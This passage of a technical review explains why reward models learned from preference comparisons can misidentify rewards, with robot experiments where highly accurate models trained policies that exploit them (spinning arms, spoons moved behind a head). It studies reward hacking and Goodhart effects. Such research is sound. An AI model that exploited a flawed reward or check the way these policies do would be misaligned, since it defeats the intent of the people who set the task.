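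Pessimism helps by keeping the agent near options that the data cover. Given all four boxes, a pessimistic agent would favour the large red one, whose reward the labels have established. If it can choose only between a large blue box and a small red one, it still chooses wrongly. When the reference is the average training box, these two boxes are equally far from it in opposite directions and receive the same penalty, so the small red box keeps its higher score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers of language models get some of the benefit of pessimism when they penalise a policy for departing from the original model, since this keeps the policy within familiar text.

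### Conditions from causal inference

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe preference data for language models the way statisticians describe a medical trial. The treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the label. Each person also has a potential label for every treatment they did not receive, which is the label they would have given. A reward model has to predict these potential labels from the labels people gave, which is possible under a few conditions.

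Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the person would give to exactly that prompt and those responses. It would fail if, for example, the rating software cut off the end of a response, because the person would then be labeling a different text.

Unconfoundedness means that no unobserved factor influences both which texts people see and how they judge them. It may fail when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than lay people do. A model trained on their labels could learn that jargon improves answers on these topics, and then use it with lay readers too. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the correlation between expertise and topic.

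Positivity means that every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing in the data. No collection of texts comes close to meeting this condition, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two conditions on features. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of features of the prompt and the response determines the reward. If the model lacks one of these features, it attributes that feature's effect to whatever accompanies it. Latent positivity means that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing.

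Latent positivity requires every combination of features to have some chance of appearing. The boxes violate this condition because large blue boxes and small red ones never appear. Text comes close to violating it. Questions about work mostly receive formal answers, so there is little evidence about how people would like a casual one. Complete answers are rarely short, so it is hard to tell whether raters reward completeness or length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish perfect correlation, which makes it impossible to separate two features, from strong correlation, which makes separating them require much more data. They attribute the loss of accuracy in their experiment to strong correlation.

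The required combinations include features of the prompt, even though both responses answer the same prompt. Such a feature cancels out of the comparison only if it adds the same amount to both rewards. The kind of task doesn't do that, because a summary should be more concise than creative writing. The data must therefore contain concise and wordy responses to both kinds of task. If raters differ in unobserved ways, each group must also see all the combinations.

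These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because variation between datasets can make up for a lack of variation within each one. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) examines prediction from data gathered in several environments. In its model, no method can separate a distractor from the causal features if the distractor relates to the outcome in the same way in every environment. Separation succeeds if the differences between environments cover every direction in which the distractors can vary, which takes at least $k+1$ environments for $k$ distractors. In the box example, adding data from a second workshop where the large boxes are blue would be enough.

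Differences between raters can also help separate features that vary together. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a learner can recover the causal features from several people's labels if, among other conditions, every person's reward depends on all of these features and no spurious feature influences everyone. A bias that all raters share, such as a liking for long answers, would violate the last condition.

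### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Even if people compared every possible pair any number of times, the labels would not determine the reward completely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to a reward function have no effect on a given kind of data. Some of these changes are harmless because the best policy stays the same, but others make a bad policy look best.

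Potential shaping is a harmless change to a reward function because it leaves the best policy the same in any environment. It attaches a number $\Phi$ to each situation and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how quickly rewards lose value with delay. Without discounting, for example, it could add 5 points for entering a corridor and deduct them on leaving. Over a complete trajectory, everything cancels except the number attached to the starting situation. If that number is the same for all starting situations, every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount, so no comparison reveals the change.

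Skalse and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories leave only one other thing undetermined, the rewards for situations that the agent can't reach in the training environment. These rewards make no difference while the environment stays the same. If the workshop never contains a large blue box, the learned reward for picking one up can take any value, which becomes a problem when someone brings one in. Skalse and colleagues note that when a new environment leads to very different situations, the learned reward for them depends mostly on the tendencies of the learning algorithm. In the two-feature example, those tendencies favoured colour.

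Other gaps in the data can change the best policy even within the training environment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes three, all under the usual assumption that people compare two segments by their summed rewards.

If raters never make errors, more labels may not reveal which action is best. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The risky action is better because it averages 0.5. If the win were only 9 points, it would average −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But in both cases an error-free rater prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, so the labels are identical. Random errors would help, since under the Bradley-Terry model their frequency depends on the gap in reward between the two outcomes. The rater would wrongly prefer safety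 to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons for an 11-point win, and once in 8,100 for a 9-point win. Enough labels on that pair could then identify the best action in theory, but hardly in practice.

In tasks that can end early, adding the same amount to the reward for every step can change the best policy. In a maze where each step loses 1 point, the best policy heads straight for the exit. Adding 2 points to every step turns the loss into a gain, so the best policy is to avoid the exit forever. Comparisons between segments with the same number of steps don't change, because both totals rise by the same amount. Knox and colleagues found that standard reward learning failed catastrophically in such mazes without a workaround. This is consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which assumes that raters also compare complete trajectories of different lengths.

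The discount factor can remain unknown too. If each segment is a single step, as in most preference data for language models, discounting has no effect on the comparison. It can still affect which policy is best if present choices influence later rewards. For example, at a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 3 points two steps from now is worth 2.43 points, so it is better than 1 point now. At 0.5 it is worth 0.75 points, so 1 point now is better.

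These three problems disappear if people judge segments by regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function whose best policies are correct, with or without rating errors. In their experiments, regret also predicted human choices better than summed rewards did. Their proof assumes that the data include every possible pair of segments, so it does not apply when some combinations of size and colour are missing.

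If the rater's attention and habits can differ from pair to pair, as in Xing's model, every reward function can fit the choice probabilities exactly. Even if habit is ruled out, every reward function that ranks each compared pair in the order most raters chose still fits, because the attention multiplier can scale each reward gap to the required size.

### Exact scores and one-bit labels

More detailed feedback does not prevent causal confusion in this example, which suggests that the one-bit limit Hwang and colleagues cite is not the main cause. Suppose the rater reports exact rewards, and the large red box scores 2 points more than the small blue one. A single pair then establishes that $w_s + 3w_c = 2$, which would take unlimited comparisons with one-bit labels. But every further pair gives the same equation, so gradient descent from zero again ends at (0.2, 0.6), and the model still prefers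 the small red box to the large blue one.

The results of Skalse and colleagues show that this holds beyond the example. Exact total rewards for complete trajectories determine the reward function no further than unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons do, except for a constant that cancels out in comparisons. Scores can add more under other models of the rater. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each response's reward has an average and a spread, and comparisons do not determine the zero point or the unit of the reward scale. The paper proves that two absolute judgements per response, the probabilities that its reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, determine both. But knowing the zero point and unit would not show whether the rater cared about size or colour.

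One-bit labels can separate two features if the features don't always vary together across the pairs. Suppose a rater labels 50 comparisons with the difference (1, 3) in size and colour and 50 with (1, −3), making errors as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. By the Fisher information, the estimated size weight will be about 2, with a standard error of 0.31, and the colour weight about 0, with a standard error of 0.10. These 100 labels carry at most 100 bits in total, but they separate the two features, which even exact scores on the original pairs could not do.

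Because each label carries little information, chance matches are more likely when labels are few, and partially correlated features take more comparisons to separate. If two binary features correlate at 0.99, they disagree in one pair out of 200. An exact score for one such pair settles both weights, whereas one-bit labels may take 20,000 comparisons. If the scores contain random errors, the correlation inflates the variance of the estimated weights by the same factor as it does with labels, although the variance starts lower.

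*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking people for the best of three options makes it possible to learn how their preferences for different options correlate, which pairwise comparisons do not allow. But these correlations describe which options the same people tend to like, and adding another large red box as a third option would not show whether people like it for its size or its colour. A second one-bit answer, reporting which of the two decided the choice, could show this. If a reliable rater answers "size", a single comparison between a large red box and a small blue one is enough to rule out the colour model.

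## Robot experiments in which accurate reward models trained failing policies

In the box example, size and colour never vary separately, so comparisons cannot distinguish their effects. Tien and colleagues looked for causal confusion in data that seem much better, with tens of thousands of error-free labels on varied behaviour and every quantity that the true reward depends on among the model's inputs. They found it in three simulated robot tasks. The reward models ranked unseen pairs with 93 to 98 per cent accuracy, but the policies trained on them did far worse than policies trained on the true reward.

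### Tasks, trajectories and labels

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. The true reward subtracts the distance to the target and a penalty for strong torques. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and the reward depends on factors such as the distance to the mouth, the food eaten and spilled, and the force on the person. In Itch Scratching, a robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm by touching the skin near the spot, moving the point of contact between touches, and keeping the force below a limit. The reward models also received distractors, such as the joint angles in all three tasks and the angular velocities in Reacher.

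To obtain good and bad behaviour, the team trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random with a probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent at each step. They recorded 40, 120 or 324 trajectories and compared every pair, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 labels. A program labelled each pair by choosing the trajectory with the higher true reward. Because many labels can be inferred from others, even the largest set contains at most 2,240 bits of information.

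The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The team tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. They repeated this with three random seeds and trained policies on the true reward for comparison.

### High accuracy and low success

The table gives the results for 52,326 labels. "Failing policy" means the policy trained on the learned reward, and "good policy" means the one trained on the true reward.

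| Task | Test accuracy | Success, failing / good policy | Learned reward, failing / good policy | True reward, failing / good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 / 0.827 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 / 0.990 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 / 0.970 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

All three tasks meet the conditions for reward misidentification. In each task, the failing policy scores higher than the good one under the learned reward, so that reward is at fault.

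The accuracy test was also fairly easy. If each of the six levels of randomness supplied the same number of trajectories, about five in six test pairs contained trajectories from different levels. A model could rank many of those pairs correctly just by detecting how random the behaviour was.

### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

The Reacher policy folds its arm and spins it as fast as it can. In the training data, states with high angular velocity had slightly higher rewards, so the model learned a small positive weight on velocity. The arms in that data moved too slowly for the weight to matter much, but it applies at any speed, so spinning earns more learned reward than reaching the target. The same model correctly ranks a trajectory with a folded arm below one that reaches the target, unless the folded arm also spins.

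In Feeding, the confusion involves a causal feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward depends on the distance between them, but the model learned to use the signed offset. Suppose the offset is −30 cm when the spoon is 30 cm in front of the mouth and +10 cm when it is 10 cm behind. In front of the mouth, a higher offset always means a smaller distance, so a reward that increases with the offset ranks positions correctly. Behind the mouth, the learned reward keeps rising even though the distance is growing. Most recorded trajectories approached from the front, so the data contained little evidence against this rule. The trained robot moves the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

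The Itch Scratching policy turns the last section of the arm in a circle while holding its tip near the itch. The model had learned a signed offset instead of a distance, as in Feeding, and had put too much weight on the commands to two of the arm's joints. These commands are causal features too, because the true reward penalizes large actions, but the model rewarded movement that the penalty should have discouraged.

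### What more labels changed

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller datasets and added HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run forwards. The table shows success rates, with the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs in brackets.

| Task | 780 labels | 7,140 labels | 52,326 labels | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.040 (0.939) | 0.053 (0.962) | 0.100 (0.966) | 0.827 |
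| Feeding | 0.057 (0.891) | 0.437 (0.960) | 0.603 (0.976) | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.000 (0.869) | 0.003 (0.918) | 0.013 (0.928) | 0.970 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.397 (0.971) | 0.647 (0.993) | 0.330 (0.997) | 0.860 |

Only Feeding improved substantially with more labels. In Reacher, the success rate rose slightly, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 with the smallest dataset to −42.7 with the largest. Policies for a fifth task, landing a spacecraft, also failed at every dataset size, scoring between −6,272 and −747, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 179.

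In HalfCheetah, comparing the two policies under the learned reward helps distinguish a misidentified reward from a failure of reinforcement learning. With 780 labels, the failing policy scored 1,608 and the good one 1,101, so the model had misidentified the reward. With 7,140 labels, the scores were almost equal, at 684 and 676. With 52,326 labels, the good policy scored 816 and the failing one 191, yet the success rate was the lowest of the three. The reward now ranked the policies correctly, but reinforcement learning failed to find a good one. The team attributes the better reward models to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is an input to the model.

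### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

If fast spinning is missing from both the training and the test pairs, a reward model can overrate it without losing any accuracy, and reinforcement learning may still produce a policy that spins fast.

The resulting damage is called regret: the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the policy that optimising the learned reward produces. A choice between single actions shows how a small average error can allow a large regret. Let $\epsilon$ be the average absolute error of the learned reward on the test data. Let $q$ be the share of the test data taken up by the truly best action or by the action with the highest learned reward, whichever is rarer. Then

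$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{\epsilon}{q}$$

The agent picks the wrong action only if the model underrates the best action, overrates the chosen one, or both, and these two errors must add up to at least the regret. Each error contributes to the average error in proportion to how often its action appears in the data. With an average error of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.1 if each action makes up at least a tenth of the data. If one of them makes up only a hundred-thousandth, the bound allows a regret of 1,000. For fixed data, a small enough error guarantees a small regret, but no error above zero is small enough for all datasets. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) for the general point that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation.

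Comparing the numbers in two reward functions directly doesn't solve this problem. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal without changing the ranking of policies, and that when rewards are very small, reversing their signs also reverses the ranking even though the numbers hardly change. STARC distances first remove differences that can't affect the ranking, such as scale and potential shaping, and are proved to give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. But computing one requires the true reward and the environment's transition rules, so it is mainly useful in simulations and in theory.

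The strength of the optimisation matters too. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study robots that plan with a learned reward. At each step, the planner draws 256 variations on a plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations, scores them with the learned reward, and gives the higher-scoring plans more weight. The paper proves that

$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \leq \sigma_e \, s$$

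Here the gain is the improvement over giving all the plans equal weight, $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward's error across the plans, and $s$ measures how selective the planner is. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best $k$ of $N$ plans, $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$. With an error spread of 0.1, the gain can fall short of the prediction by up to 0.17 when the planner chooses evenly among the best 64 of 256 plans, and by up to 1.6 when it always chooses the single best. An error shared by all the plans does no harm because it doesn't change which plan scores highest.

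### Three diagnostics

Tien and colleagues used three methods to examine the failures. One was gradient saliency, which measures how much the learned reward would change if an input changed slightly, for every input at every step of a trajectory. They took this method from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) and also recorded how widely each input varied. In Reacher, the gradient for angular velocity was small, but the spinning arm reached very high velocities. For example, a slope of 0.01 would add at most 0.05 to the reward per step while the velocity stays below 5, but 0.5 at a velocity of 50. In Feeding, the gradient for the offset stayed nearly constant, whereas in a correct model it would change sign once the spoon passed the mouth.

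Saliency can show which inputs a model responds to, but a person has to know which responses are wrong. It also describes the model only near the trajectory examined, so its findings are best treated as hypotheses to test. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* tests one in a small grid world. The model's outputs closely matched the true reward there, but a saliency map suggested that it had learned a different rule. In a changed environment, the outputs differed significantly from the true reward, and the learned reward would have sent an agent to an object that destroys the goal. The researchers had fitted this model to exact reward values, so the mistake didn't come from the limited information in comparisons.

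EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, measures how far two reward functions differ on a chosen set of states and actions. It first removes differences due to potential shaping, then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two functions and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. For a reward model of the usual size, Tien and colleagues measured a distance from the true reward of 0.233 (a correlation of about 0.89) on the states in its training data, and 0.598 (about 0.28) on the states that the policy visited during reinforcement learning. EPIC can show where a learned reward goes wrong, but only if someone knows the true reward and includes those states in the comparison.

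*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which introduced EPIC, proves that regret approaches zero as the EPIC distance does. This result requires a distribution that covers all states and actions, which recordings of a few policies don't provide. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret under their definition, which compares all pairs of policies instead of only the optimal ones.

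Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the training data. To estimate it, Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator network to tell individual steps in 50 trajectories from the training data apart from those in 50 trajectories from the trained policy. They used the discriminator's confidence to estimate how much more common each step is in one source than in the other. Averaging these estimates over each source gives the divergence in each direction, and they report the sum. For Feeding with error-free labels and complete inputs, the sum was 4.7. Two bell curves with the same spread would have this divergence if their centres were about 2.2 standard deviations apart.

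A large divergence shows that the reward model is scoring data unlike its training data. The policy may still be good, because any policy that improves on the recorded behaviour must also differ from it. Unlike EPIC, the divergence estimate doesn't require the true reward, so developers could use it as a warning when people provide the labels.

### Two repairs that failed

The failing policies left the training data, so the team tried to keep them closer to it. They reduced the learned reward by the discriminator's estimate of the KL divergence, multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. Performance became even worse with all of these penalties. The discriminator stayed fixed while the policy trained, and the team concludes that it was another learned function the agent could exploit.

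Such penalties may still work in other settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also uses a discriminator to keep the states and actions a policy visits close to those of a reference policy. It reports higher true reward in all the environments it tested, and often better results with the chi-squared divergence than with KL. Chi-squared divergence averages the squares of frequency ratios instead of their logarithms, so it more heavily penalises behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. These experiments used flawed rewards from an existing set of test environments, not rewards fitted to comparisons, so they don't show that the method would have prevented the robot policies from failing.

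Another way to limit exploitation is to stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and Griffin, 2023) finds that optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to a point and then reduces it. The paper derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline and bounds the resulting regret. A policy produced by stopping early may still perform much worse than the best one.

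The second attempted fix was to label the behaviour that the learned reward produced. In each round, the team sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with one another and with the original trajectories, added the labels to the dataset, and continued training the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the test error was still very low and the policies still performed poorly. The paper describes this as a preliminary exploration and doesn't identify why it failed. Only 45 of the 445 or more new pairs in each round compared the latest trajectories with one another. The rest compared them with older behaviour, which may provide little information about how to improve the current policy.

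Bakshi and Bose had more success with the same idea. They trained a reward model on 250 simulated labels for a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, let the planner optimise it, and then collected 250 more labels on the planner's trajectories. When the planner optimised hard against the resulting model, it opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for a model trained on 500 labels from the original data. The average true return rose from 504 to 834. The two studies used different tasks, optimisers and methods of choosing pairs, and neither isolates the reason for the different outcomes.

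### Limits of the experiments

Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit reward misidentification, so their results show that it can happen but not how often it does. A program supplied the labels, and it applied the reward formula more consistently than people would. The averages come from three seeds, so small differences, such as success rates of 0.040 and 0.053 in Reacher, may be due to chance. The networks were small, their inputs were short lists of measurements, and the team tuned the training settings only on the medium-sized dataset.

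The saliency maps don't prove that a feature caused a failure. Removing inputs and retraining gives stronger evidence, and in Reacher it greatly improved performance. In Feeding, removing distractors could not fix the problem with the signed offset, because the true reward depends on the distance calculated from that offset.

### Later experiments

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports that policies failed on HalfCheetah even though the task's true reward is simple. The team trained a reward model and a policy together, as Christiano and colleagues had done, then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the first policy trained for 1 million to 8 million steps, depending on the run, while the team collected them. Longer training improved the first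 policy but made the new ones worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that data coverage explains the result. A policy trained for longer supplies mostly good trajectories, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the change from bad behaviour to good that a new policy must make. In a grid world with two rooms, single reward networks gave falsely high rewards to some states in the rarely visited room. Averaging five networks lowered these rewards, and all the new policies then did at least as well as the original ones. The team cautions that averaging may not work on larger problems.

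A reward model can also reinforce a specific error while overall performance improves. Luo and colleagues trained policies to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scores camera images against an instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they trained on the simulator's signal for task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials after training on the learned reward, compared with 10.0 per cent after training on task completion.

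The usual accuracy measure did not show this error. The reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time, close to guessing, when the failure was a wrong-drawer failure. Wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17 per cent of the initial policy's failures. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and the model easily distinguished them from successes.

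Some current robot reward models have low accuracy. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three of them with human judgements of real robot videos. The models ranked 72 to 77 per cent of pairs correctly on simple pick-and-place tasks but only 52 to 62 per cent on tool use, and they gave high rewards to unsafe or careless behaviour. The paper attributes this to a shortage of recorded failures. This is also a coverage problem, but a test against human judgements reveals it before anyone trains a policy.

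Higher accuracy sometimes leads to better policies. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that its method generally improved both reward model accuracy and the resulting policies on four simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), by contrast, reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences produced similar policies across 12 tasks.

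Bakshi and Bose provide the closest confirmation with human labels. One of them compared 300 pairs of clips of the drawer task without knowing their true rewards. The reward model predicted held-out labels with 0.97 accuracy, the highest of any model in the study. The policy that imitated demonstrations opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs. When the planner started from this policy and optimised hard against the learned reward, it failed in all 20 runs, with the arm pulling about 10 cm short of the handle.

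The author could not choose in 55 of the 300 pairs. When a program ordered all 300 by true return, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when 55 random pairs were left out. With only the 245 pairs that the author had decided, the robot never opened the drawer, even when the program supplied the correct order. The planner apparently needed the order of close pairs, which the accuracy figure barely reflected. The experiment confirms that an accurate reward model can make a working policy fail, although the paper doesn't trace the failure to a distractor.

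Optimisation improved results on a window-opening task with every number of labels tried, and with 2,000 simulated labels it no longer did harm on the drawer task. To find out why accuracy predicted performance so poorly, Bakshi and Bose measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones across the plans the planner was choosing between. For the drawer model trained on 500 simulated labels, held-out accuracy was 0.88 but this correlation was 0.07. For a model trained on crowd workers' labels of a hopping robot, the correlation was 0.08 across individual steps in the labelled data but 0.66 across the planner's options. They therefore recommend testing a reward model on the options the optimiser will choose between.

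## Irrelevant inputs, missing inputs and larger models

Whether a reward model learns the wrong reward depends partly on its inputs. In the robot tasks, Tien and colleagues removed distractors, hid causal features, and supplied a feature that the model would otherwise have had to compute from others. They also varied the network's size. After each change, they trained a new policy on the newly learned reward.

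### Removing distractors

The Reacher reward model takes 13 numbers as input. Five are causal: three for the offset between the arm's tip and the target, and two for the joint torques. The eight distractors are the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the two angular velocities and the target's coordinates. With 7,140 labels, performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in, and removing all of them drastically improved the policy.

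A linear reward model suggests why the damage might add up in this way. Suppose distractor $i$ has a small wrong weight $w_i$, and the policy can push that input beyond its usual range by as much as $m_i$. The policy can then collect up to $|w_i|\,m_i$ of extra learned reward per step without earning any true reward. If it can push several distractors at once, the gains add up. This is only a rough guide, since the Reacher model was a neural network.

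The model with all 13 inputs also treated some causal features wrongly. Its reward rose with the offset from the target along one axis, and it penalised torque at one joint but rewarded it at the other. When inputs vary together, such errors can cancel out on the training pairs.

Removing the distractors also slightly raised accuracy on held-out pairs. The comparisons therefore contained some evidence against the distractors that the original model had not fully used. The small gain in accuracy was a poor indicator of how much the policy would improve.

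The next table gives the number of inputs in each of the three tasks and the KL divergence between the training data and the trained policy's behaviour. For Reacher, the paper shows the divergence only in a chart.

| Task | Causal inputs | Distractor inputs | KL with distractors | KL without distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5 | 8 | much higher | much lower |
| Feeding | 19 | 21 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
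| Itch Scratching | 19 | 23 | 18.7 | 8.6 |

Feeding is the exception. When the team removed the distractors, the divergence rose and the policy did not improve, because the signed spoon offset is a causal feature and stayed in the input. This may also have removed useful information, since the paper's formula for the true reward in Feeding includes the spoon's current position, but its list of inputs counts that position as a distractor.

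The Itch Scratching figures also need some caution, because the paper gives the same divergence, 8.570, for a model without distractors and for a model with an added scratching indicator. It is unclear whether these are the same model. If they are, the drop from 18.7 would not be due to removing the distractors alone.

An earlier version of the study shows how a reward model can come to rely on a distractor. The team gave a linear reward model a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the mouth and the amount of food eaten, and then added raw measurements. Success rates fell as the number of raw measurements grew, even though the model still had the hand-picked features. In both Feeding and Itch Scratching, the model learned a large weight for a force reading. All successful recordings involved some contact with the person, whereas in most failures the robot dropped the food or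 swung its arm without touching anyone. The feeding robot learned to press the spoon against the person's head or torso, and the scratching robot pressed its tool against its own base.

Contact is part of feeding and scratching, so this correlation is not due to chance or an odd choice of recordings. It also appeared in better data, recorded while a person steered the robot. With these recordings, the policy still earned more true reward if the model received the hand-picked features and fewer raw measurements.

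Removing distractors requires knowing which inputs they are. Hwang and colleagues start from the same finding but keep the distractors and ask raters for short written reasons.

### Hiding causal features

A reward model can also fail because it has too few inputs. When the Feeding model could not observe the food, the success rate of the policy trained on it fell from 0.973 to 0.040. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations reached 0.990. (The figure of 0.973 for complete inputs is well above the 0.603 in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either is far above 0.040.)

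The policy doesn't need the food inputs to choose movements. If the robot holds the spoon level and moves it smoothly, the food stays on the spoon, so the positions of the spoon and the head are enough to choose the next movement. During training, the simulator counts the food and includes the count in the true reward. Movements that spill food earn less reward, so the policy learns to avoid them without observing the food.

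A reward model scores a trajectory step by step, using only its own inputs. If those inputs omit the food, they can be identical for a full spoon at the mouth and an empty one. The model must then give both the same reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for keeping the food on the spoon.

The labels still depend on the food, and the model attributes the food's effect to inputs correlated with it. In the saliency maps, the reward depended more strongly on one joint angle, two components of the action, and one component of the offset between spoon and mouth. This offset component is causal, which explains why the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but did not keep the food on it.

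EPIC distances, which measure how far the learned reward differs from the true one, reveal this failure earlier than the others.

| Feeding reward model | EPIC distance on training states | EPIC distance on states the policy visited | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causal features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 | 4.7 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 | 45.7 |

The distances correspond to correlations with the true reward of about 0.95 and 0.81 for the complete model, and 0.06 and 0.02 for the model without food inputs. Without food inputs, the learned reward was therefore nearly unrelated to the true reward, even on the training states. An experimenter who knows the true reward could detect this before training a policy, which was not possible with the distractors.

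It is easy to accidentally omit inputs that the true reward depends on. Designers of reinforcement learning tasks choose observations that let an agent act well, but the reward function can use other quantities directly from the simulator. Tien and colleagues had to add features to the default observations to give their reward models all the information the true reward requires.

If no sensor measures a causal feature, a learner can estimate it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. With $b(s)$ as the probability of state $s$ and $\phi(s,a)$ as the features of taking action $a$ in that state, the learner uses the average

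$$\phi_b(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,\phi(s,a)$$

If the robot believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the food is still on the spoon, the feature "food on spoon" has the value 0.8. This belief depends on a model of the world, which may be wrong. If the model underestimates how easily food falls off, the feature's value is too high in trajectories with rough movements. The paper traces how such errors distort the features of whole trajectories and then the learned reward. Its analysis assumes that the true reward is linear in the features.

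### Larger networks

Tien and colleagues also compared their usual reward network with one that had three hidden layers of 256 units. For Feeding, which has 40 inputs, the larger network has about 142,000 weights, compared with about 14,000 in the usual one.

| Hidden layers | EPIC distance on training states | EPIC distance on states the policy visited |
|---|---|---|
| 128, 64 | 0.233 | 0.598 |
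| 256, 256, 256 | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the training states but further from it on the states the policy reached, where the two rewards were almost uncorrelated. A flexible network can fit the comparisons more closely, but its output can also vary more where there are no comparisons. An experimenter who chose between the two networks by their fit to the training states would pick the worse one.

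Network size had a more mixed effect on the policies. With 780 labels, larger networks led to worse policies. Accuracy on held-out pairs also tended to fall, so this looks like ordinary overfitting. With 52,326 labels, policies in Feeding improved steadily as the network grew. In Reacher they improved at first, but still larger networks led to worse policies than the smallest network did.

The divergence from the training data often rose with network size. In one comparison of the two networks above, it rose from 25.4 to 32.8 in Feeding but fell from 64.2 to 57.7 in Reacher. The largest rise was in Reacher, from 22.2 with a smaller network to 88.9 with a network of four hidden layers.

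For the earlier version of the study, the team trained models ranging from a linear one to a network with two layers of 256 units on 2,000 labels. Success tended to decline as the models grew, especially when raw measurements were among the inputs, and the team warned that reward hacking was likely to increase with model size. The later results with more labels don't support such a general claim. In the Feeding task, a larger network helped, perhaps because it could better represent relations such as distance, which is not a weighted sum of offsets. All these networks were also tiny by current standards, so the experiments provide little evidence about models with billions of weights.

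### A feature that combines several conditions

In Itch Scratching, the reward model failed even though its inputs were enough, in principle, to calculate whether a scratch had occurred. The true reward counts a scratch only if conditions on place, movement and force all hold at the same time. The inputs included the tool's current and previous positions, its current and previous force, and its offset from the itch.

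Tien and colleagues then added an input called "scratched", which directly indicates whether all the conditions hold. Performance improved sharply, and the divergence from the training data fell from 15.6 to 8.6.

The team suspects that reward models tend to pick up correlations that involve few variables and hold throughout a trajectory. Scratching involves many variables, each of which matters only in certain contexts. For example, moving the tool sideways counts as scratching only if the tool is touching the skin near the itch. Saliency maps fit this explanation, because the gradient for each input stayed roughly constant over time, whereas a correct model's gradients would change with the context.

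This explanation is a conjecture. Roughly constant gradients could also occur if the recordings contained too few scratches for any model to learn the rule. Each comparison also covers a whole trajectory, so the label does not indicate which steps contained a scratch, which makes a rule with several conditions harder to find. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

The indicator is also not a general remedy, because a person has to write the rule for scratching by hand. Someone who can write that rule already knows much of the reward function that was supposed to be learned from the comparisons.

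### Pruning connections to random inputs

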